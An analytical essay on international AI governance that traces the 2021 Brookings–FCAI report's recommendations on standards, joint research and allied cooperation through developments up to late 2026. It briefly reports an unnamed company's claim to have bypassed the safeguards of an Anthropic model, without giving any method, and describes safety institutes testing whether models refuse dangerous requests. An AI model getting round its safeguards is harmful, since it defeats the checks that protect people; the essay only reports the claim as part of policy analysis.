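Suppose a hiring tool recommends 30 of every 100 men who apply and 24 of every 100 women, so the women's rate is 80% of the men's. The tool would meet a standard that sets the minimum at 80% but fail one that sets it at 90%. Engineers can measure the ratio, but they can't determine which minimum is fair from their technical expertise. If the standard carries a presumption of conformity, the committee that chooses the minimum largely decides what the law requires.

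The main objection to leaving AI standards to industry-led bodies is that the people affected, such as job applicants rejected by a hiring tool, can't afford to take part in years of meetings as companies can. The public has also had trouble seeing what the committees do. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing the ones at issue, which covered toy safety. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness about how AI standards are developed, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

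In R14, the report recommends more funding for academics and companies, including small ones, to take part in standards work, and for meetings in more countries, including less developed ones. Kerry and colleagues argued that this would make standards more democratic and legitimate. They noted that China already paid for attendance at meetings held in China. The EU also funds participation, and this has made some difference. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence* entry for EN 18286 lists one of the project's fellows, Christian Grafenauer, as a convenor.

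Formal access in Europe is already fairly wide. Experts can apply to join the AI committee through their national standards body, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Anyone with a stake in a draft can comment at the enquiry stage without belonging to a national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). But unions and consumer groups have no vote at CEN and CENELEC, and the October 2025 shortcut can make their comments count for less.

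Funding would help these groups catch errors and argue for stricter limits, but the same committees would still make the decision. It would be better for legislators to set the limit and for SDOs to standardize how companies measure whether they meet it. The report doesn't make this distinction, and it even lists lack of bias among the ethical matters that standards should address.

The forum returned to standards only occasionally. Brookings lists a dialogue in October 2022 on how the EU planned to check high-risk systems. In December 2022 participants reviewed progress on the report's recommendations, and a dialogue in June 2023 covered standards in the Indo-Pacific, across the Atlantic and in Brazil's draft law. None of the ten dialogues after June 2023, up to March 2026, had AI standards as its main subject.

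### A shared research project (R15)

Kerry and colleagues proposed that the seven governments choose one or more joint research projects, and gave six criteria:

- It addresses an important global problem that countries cannot solve separately.
- It is large enough for pooled money, data, computing power and talent to matter.
- The project and its results are public goods, open to all participants and to less developed countries.
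- It serves as a test bed in which governments work through questions of regulation, ethics and risk.
- Participants can assess its progress, including on those questions.
- Governments start it, but companies, universities and civil society share in running it.

The models for the joint projects were CERN, the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station. The fourth criterion makes research a means of regulatory alignment, which the report calls a "forcing function". For example, a health project that used patient records from Canada, Germany and Japan would not be able to start until the partners had agreed on who may see the records and who is responsible for a breach.

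The history of the models gives this idea mixed support. In 1996 leading laboratories in the Human Genome Project agreed to release new DNA sequences within 24 hours, a rule that many scientists would have resisted without a joint project to finish. The partners in the space station did the opposite. Under their 1998 agreement, each keeps legal jurisdiction over the modules it supplied and over its own astronauts, so they built the station without aligning their laws. The authors also conceded that such projects had flourished in the 1990s, when the world was less divided, and that Russia had announced it would leave the station by 2025. (Russia later agreed to stay until 2028.)

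The forum discussed R15 at a roundtable in February 2022, where it considered climate change, public health, economic measurement and privacy-enhancing technologies (methods for analysing data without exposing it). In the resulting paper, Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground*, the forum recommended starting with climate monitoring and privacy-enhancing technologies. The *November AI Strategies Newsletter* (AI Strategies, 2022) dates the paper to 4 November 2022.

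Climate data and privacy-enhancing technologies are both sensible subjects for joint research, but neither would force governments to resolve many of their disagreements. Climate data mostly contain no personal information, so partners could share them without raising the dispute over the GDPR. Privacy-enhancing technologies reduce the need to resolve that dispute, because the data can stay where they are. Health research would have been a harder and more useful test of cooperation.

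### The US–EU arrangement of January 2023

On 27 January 2023, the US and the EU signed an administrative arrangement on AI for the public good. It covered five areas: extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health and medicine, the electricity grid, and agriculture. This was close to what R15 had asked for, though it involved only two of the seven governments. American officials said the two sides would build joint models while keeping American data in the US and European data in Europe, which was a way to work around a legal difference between them.

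The known results are modest. In April 2024, fifteen months after the signing, the two sides reported that their working groups had defined milestones for extreme weather, energy and emergency response, and were making progress in health and agriculture. They were still describing more plans than results. In that period, the US and Britain completed a smaller project, a competition for privacy-enhancing technologies with about $1.6 million in prizes. Entrants trained models to detect financial crime and forecast infections without pooling the underlying data, and the winners were announced in March 2023.

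### A "CERN for AI"

The most ambitious version of R15 is a permanent international laboratory. The 2021 report cited a plan by CLAIRE, a network of European AI researchers, for a research centre modelled on CERN that would apply AI to satellite observation of the climate. The report said the plan had received €50 million from the European Commission. CLAIRE wanted to strengthen European AI, but the report suggested adapting the plan to a global scale.

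In 2021, a US national commission on AI and security recommended creating a multilateral research institute in the United States. Stanford HAI's *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* later made a fuller case for such an institute. Christie Lawrence, who co-wrote the paper, had worked on international cooperation for the commission.

The EU has since used the name "CERN for AI" for its own projects. In February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", large computing centres for training AI models, and compared the scheme to a CERN for AI. The fund is 400 times CLAIRE's €50 million. In January 2026, the EU amended the rules of its supercomputing programme to let it support these centres. The Commission also launched RAISE in November 2025, a pilot that connects European researchers with computing power, data and funding,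 with an initial €107 million.

These schemes pool resources across borders, in line with the argument from scale. But they are meant to make Europe more competitive, and the gigafactories depend on private investors who will expect a return. Neither scheme gives the other six governments a share in running it, so neither could serve as the test bed that R15 describes.

CERN is also an imperfect model for a joint AI laboratory. Its founding convention rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. Its members can accept these terms because particle collisions have little commercial or military value, but the computing power and methods for an advanced AI model have a lot of both. Before sharing an AI laboratory, governments would have to agree on what it may build and who may use it.

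This matters most if China takes part. Kerry and colleagues thought China could help solve the global problems they had in mind, although R15 was addressed to seven democracies. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) offers a way to choose subjects for such work, based on how far cooperation in an area would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. The paper favours research on shared safety protocols and on ways to verify what others are doing with AI. Both need far less computing power than a CERN for AI, and rivals could work on them without building a powerful model together.

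## Cooperation among allies since 2021

The first two recommendations concern how the seven governments should deal with one another. Under R1, each would consult the other six, and other partners, before adopting an AI policy. Kerry and colleagues had two precedents for this. Canada's guidance on assessing new regulations already covered international cooperation, and the US had told its agencies to include plans for international engagement in their AI strategies. Each government would first make its own declaration, which would also cover related matters such as online platforms and data. The seven might later make a joint declaration.

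The governments never made the joint declaration, though some consultation happened anyway. In 2022, for example, American officials sent the EU comments on the draft AI Act. But a government that consults only when it chooses to can stop at any time, and even a non-binding declaration would have given the others grounds to complain if it did.

Recommendation R2 was to refine a common approach to responsible AI. All seven governments had adopted ethical principles, which overlapped a good deal. Kerry and colleagues reproduced a chart by BSA, a software trade group, comparing the principles of Australia, the EU, Japan, Singapore and the OECD on ten values. According to the chart, all five sets covered human-centred design, fairness, explainability and reducing risks, but the EU and Singapore left out promoting innovation, and Japan left out matching safeguards to risk.

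A chart like this only shows which topics the governments covered. Two governments can both endorse human oversight even if one means that a person must approve every decision and the other means that someone will look at complaints. To address this, the report offered the forum as a place to compare how governments turned their principles into guidance.

### A group of democracies

Kerry and colleagues wanted cooperation to start with like-minded democracies, partly to offer an alternative to China. They objected to China's domestic surveillance, its export of surveillance technology to other authoritarian governments, and the subsidies and trade barriers it used to become independent of foreign technology.

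The Forum did not want to end cooperation with China, where researchers had written about 3,000 AI papers in 2018 with colleagues in the US, the EU, Australia, Canada or Japan. It advised democracies to discourage a split into separate digital systems but also to prepare for one. It left harder questions to later dialogues, including how far cooperation could go and what it would cost. The report therefore offers an official deciding whether to fund a joint project with a Chinese university arguments on both sides but no method for weighing them.

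One objection is that this group leaves out most of the world. Counting the EU's 27 members, the seven governments represent 33 of the 193 UN member states. They account for almost half of the world's economic output but only about one in eight of its people. Other countries would have to live with rules they had no part in writing. The 2021 report itself cites the UN secretary-general's complaint that global discussions of AI were not inclusive enough.

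Researchers at Cambridge's Bennett School (2026) analysed 1,041 policy documents from nine international bodies. They argue that most of the world is building its own approach to AI governance around domestic solutions to shared problems, and that Western governments, preoccupied with the contest between the US and China, have missed this.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), written by three of the 2021 authors and Andrew Wyckoff, makes the fullest case for starting with a small group of countries. It argues that the G7 countries have jurisdiction over the companies that develop AI, face its risks first, and can agree faster because their interests are similar, and that other governments can then adopt what they agree on. In 2016, for instance, Japan proposed that the G7 study AI. The G7 passed the work to the OECD, whose 2019 principles became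 the basis for the G20's, which China also accepted.

The argument from jurisdiction is strong, but it doesn't clearly support this particular group. A UN scientific panel estimated in 2026 that the US has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If the aim is to control the most capable models, the smallest useful group would be the US and China. The 2025 paper accepts this for military AI, calling a US-China agreement a precondition for any wider one.

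### What governments built

| Forum | Members | Legal force | Main output on AI | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and Technology Council | US and EU | None | Joint Roadmap, shared terms, research cooperation | Apparently dormant; ministers last met in April 2024 |
| Hiroshima AI Process | G7, with a support group of some 50 governments | None | Code of conduct for developers and a reporting framework | Active; framework updated in May 2026 |
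| Council of Europe convention | European and other states, and the EU | Binding on those that ratify it | Duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| AI summits | Varies; 28 countries and the EU signed the first declaration | None | Declarations and voluntary company commitments | Most recent summit in India, February 2026 |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Ten founding members, including all seven FCAI governments | None | Joint testing and work on test methods | Continues under a name without "safety" |

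The US and the EU created the Trade and Technology Council in June 2021, and its ministers first met in Pittsburgh that September. According to CSIS's *The Fifth Ministerial of the U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council*, it had ten working groups, on subjects including export controls, investment screening and supply chains. The ministers held their sixth meeting in Leuven in April 2024, as recorded in the White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024). Senior officials reviewed progress again that September, according to the European Commission's *EU and US high-level officials meet to take stock of ongoing cooperation* (2024).

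The TTC seems to have lapsed since then without a formal end. EU trade ministers were still discussing transatlantic trade with the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on 30 November 2026, but the summary in the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Trade)* (2026) does not mention the TTC.

*Adaptation or Atrophy?*, a report from the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, praised the TTC as a bridge between officials but found few major results. The benefits of such contact are easily lost when the officials change or stop meeting. But the TTC did contribute to the G7's later work. In 2023 the US and the EU agreed through the TTC to draft a code of conduct for generative AI. The White House then obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers, and the G7 built on these in the Hiroshima AI Process.

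Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. Under the resulting code, developers should test advanced models for risks, publish the models' capabilities and limits, protect them against theft, and help people recognize AI-generated content. Since 2025, companies have been able to report how they do this by answering a common set of questions, and the OECD publishes their answers. Readers can use these to compare developers, but only on what each chooses to disclose. The process is probably the closest governments have come to R2, although it covers only developers of advanced AI.

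The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 states that is separate from the EU, produced the only treaty. In 2021 it was still studying whether to write one, and Kerry and colleagues noted that it had not settled on a definition of AI. The convention it adopted in May 2024 largely uses the OECD's definition. Five of the seven FCAI governments (Canada, the EU, Japan, the UK and the US) have signed it.

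Signing the convention does not by itself make its duties binding. It needed five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The negotiators also made large concessions to reach agreement. Although the convention has the most legal force of the agreements, it leaves much of what companies must do to each government. A state must apply the convention to its own public bodies, but for private companies it can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". It need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security.

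Britain hosted the first of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China signed the declaration there on the risks of the most capable models, but not the Seoul Declaration six months later. The 11 signatories in Seoul included all seven FCAI governments. The Paris summit of February 2025 had a much broader agenda, and the US and Britain refused to sign its declaration.

A more lasting product of the summits is the network of AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models. The founding members were the seven FCAI governments plus France, Kenya and South Korea, so the membership is close to that envisaged in the 2021 report. In a joint exercise, institutes run the same tests on the same model and compare the results. If they disagree on whether the model refuses dangerous requests, they can check whether the cause is the language of the prompts, the version of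 the model or the way they scored its answers. Governments need to settle such details before they can rely on each other's tests.

### The change in US policy

In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety. At the Paris summit, Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, and a few months later, in June, the US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the US rejected centralized international control of AI.

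The administration still wanted partners, but mainly as buyers of American technology. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for spreading American AI systems, hardware and standards around the world. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) had criticized Washington for concentrating on export controls against China and devoting few resources to AI in developing countries. In April 2025, Xi Jinping had called on China to help countries of the Global South build up their technology. At the India summit in February 2026, Kratsios offered to help other countries achieve "strategic autonomy".

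A government can export AI without agreeing with its allies on how to regulate it. An ally that buys American chips and models may adopt American technical standards with them, whereas under R1 it would have a say before the US government decided.

### Security, chips and access to models

Kerry and colleagues excluded national security from the 2021 report and gave export controls and investment screening one paragraph, without describing how governments should coordinate them. They could defend this as keeping the project manageable. Security became harder to keep separate as models grew more capable, because a model that can help engineers find and fix faults in a hospital's software can also help an attacker find them. By 2025, Kerry and colleagues were writing that AI's dual uses had brought national security into the discussion of governance.

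US export rules on AI chips treated allies differently. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a security rule that sorted countries by how freely they could buy advanced American AI chips. Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan were in the most favoured group, but Singapore and 17 of the EU's 27 members were not. The rule split the EU's single market, even though the US had spent three years working with the EU on AI through the TTC. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025. That August, in a joint trade statement that came out of a dispute over tariffs, the EU said it planned to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to align its technology security requirements with those of the US.

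In June 2026, the US applied export controls to AI models themselves. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 12 June that the controls would cover any transfer of its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to a location outside the US or to a foreign person inside it. An official told Axios that another company had claimed to have bypassed Mythos's safeguards, and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 entirely, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios the government's decision showed that officials no longer considered the strategy behind their own export programme relevant.

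The controls applied equally to a British hospital and a Chinese military laboratory. At the G7 summit a few days later, Lutnick proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models, according to *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. The article also notes that a complete ban on foreign users is hard to enforce, and that China had reportedly gained access to Mythos anyway.

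The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after the letter, but other governments had learned that they could lose access to a leading American model overnight. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that such volatility undercuts global safety and governance. R1 was meant to prevent this kind of surprise, though an urgent security concern might well have overridden a promise to consult.

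### The summits of 2026

The G7 leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. They invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, and discussed supply chains, infrastructure and the sharing of information about AI incidents. Tanner and colleagues point out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, even though its reporting framework had been updated only a month earlier. The OECD runs the framework, so it can continue without the leaders' attention, but companies may feel less pressure to take part.

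The leaders did endorse regulatory alignment in one area, children's safety online. They called for advanced economies to replace isolated national rules with a compatible framework, including AI systems that adapt to a user's age. Perhaps this was easier because nearly every government wants to protect children and the subject has little to do with military competition.

Later that month, the US held the second summit of Pax Silica, a group it had launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI infrastructure and critical minerals. Ten new members joined, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. The group's founding declaration is non-binding. The State Department also offered grants of $1 million to $50 million for a system to track and speed up shipments, starting with a pilot in Panama's ports.

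Pax Silica covers much of what the 2021 report left out, and most of the FCAI governments belong to it. But the agreement is about supplying AI and contains little on making it safe or fair. At the forum's dialogue on 23 July, several participants questioned what Pax Silica could offer without a public plan. Participants said many of its members wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models.

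The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, addressed the complaint about exclusion by opening participation to all 193 member states, along with companies, researchers and civil society. A panel of 40 scientists presented its first report, which made no policy recommendations to avoid politicizing its evidence. In written consultations before the meeting, governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

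This difference in priorities helps explain why a larger forum finds it harder to agree. A government without data centres or trained engineers may reasonably care more about getting access to AI than about testing the most advanced models. The US sent a working-level official, who emphasized adoption and economic growth. The General Assembly has so far authorized only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

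China offered developing countries a different organization. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China's premier had proposed a year earlier. Chinese officials contrasted it with an exclusive club and presented it as a way for countries to build their own AI industries. No Western country signed, and few African ones did. Speakers at the FCAI dialogue thought it was more display than commitment, and that China had done more for other countries by releasing models that anyone can download.

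Several participants worried that Pax Silica and the new Chinese organization would together reinforce a division into two camps. One aim of the 2021 report was to avoid such a division, although its plan for a democratic counterweight to China carried some of the same risk.

Relations between the US and the EU have remained poor since the summer. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, identifies the White House's attempt to annex Greenland early in the year as a turning point for European officials. Yet he finds the two sides gradually moving closer on the substance of AI governance and children's safety. If he is right, similar rules are not enough for cooperation, because officials also need to trust that the other side will keep to an agreement.

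### How the authors' view developed

The forum's agenda changed as diplomacy on AI changed. Brookings lists forum dialogues on generative AI in 2023, AI in Africa and the safety institutes in 2024, and national control over AI systems in 2025. The forum also became more interested in coordination among multiple forums than in one programme for seven governments.

In their 2025 paper, Kerry and colleagues argued against a central regulator for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea that the UN secretary-general and OpenAI's leaders had supported. They thought AI was changing too fast, and raised too many kinds of problems, for one body to handle. They preferred a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, where data can take another route when one connection fails. If the UN could not agree on testing, for example, the safety institutes could go ahead, and standards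 bodies could later adopt their methods.

The report also cited Metcalfe's law, under which the value of a network grows with the square of the number of its members. This part of the argument is weaker, because each connection takes up officials' time and helps only if someone can use it. Ten forums have 45 possible pairs and 20 forums have 190, but a small country might have three people to follow all of them.

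Events in 2025 and 2026 partly supported the idea of a network of forums. The OECD kept the Hiroshima reporting framework going while the US-EU Trade and Technology Council (TTC) lapsed, so the failure of one forum did not end all cooperation. But when the US restricted access to Anthropic's models, other forums could not restore it, because having several forums helps little when one government controls what they all need.

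In April 2026, the forum returned to the problem of too many bodies working on AI governance. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft report that sorts AI policy documents into 15 layers, up from eight in 2020, and traces how they connect. An "anchor" is a document that others build on, and a "hook" connects a new document to it. For example, a company might reuse its answers to the Hiroshima questions when preparing the disclosures that the EU AI Act requires. According to the draft, governance can be coherent in this way even if governments' rules don't converge.

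Mapping countries' requirements against each other is more realistic than expecting seven governments to agree on common rules, but it gives up part of the 2021 report's argument. A small company can use such a map to see that two countries ask for nearly the same information, but it still has to comply with both sets of rules.

In *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (July 2026), Kerry wrote that the American restrictions had treated allies as adversaries and encouraged them to do the same. He compared the episode to Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures of American surveillance. Kerry was acting commerce secretary at the time and saw European customers look for alternatives to US technology companies. He noted that by 2026 some 46 countries were publicly funding about 135 projects to build AI under their own control.

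Kerry called for renewed work with trusted partners in the G7 and for safety reviews of leading models through the network of institutes. Joint reviews could have given the allies common evidence about the alleged weakness in Mythos, though Washington would still have decided who could use the model. He also wanted Congress to pass laws on model reviews, risk assessment, privacy and transparency. He pointed out that within a few weeks the administration had gone from opposing any AI regulation to negotiating voluntary reviews, and then to effectively shutting down the most advanced models. Allies could hardly align their rules with a policy that changed so quickly.
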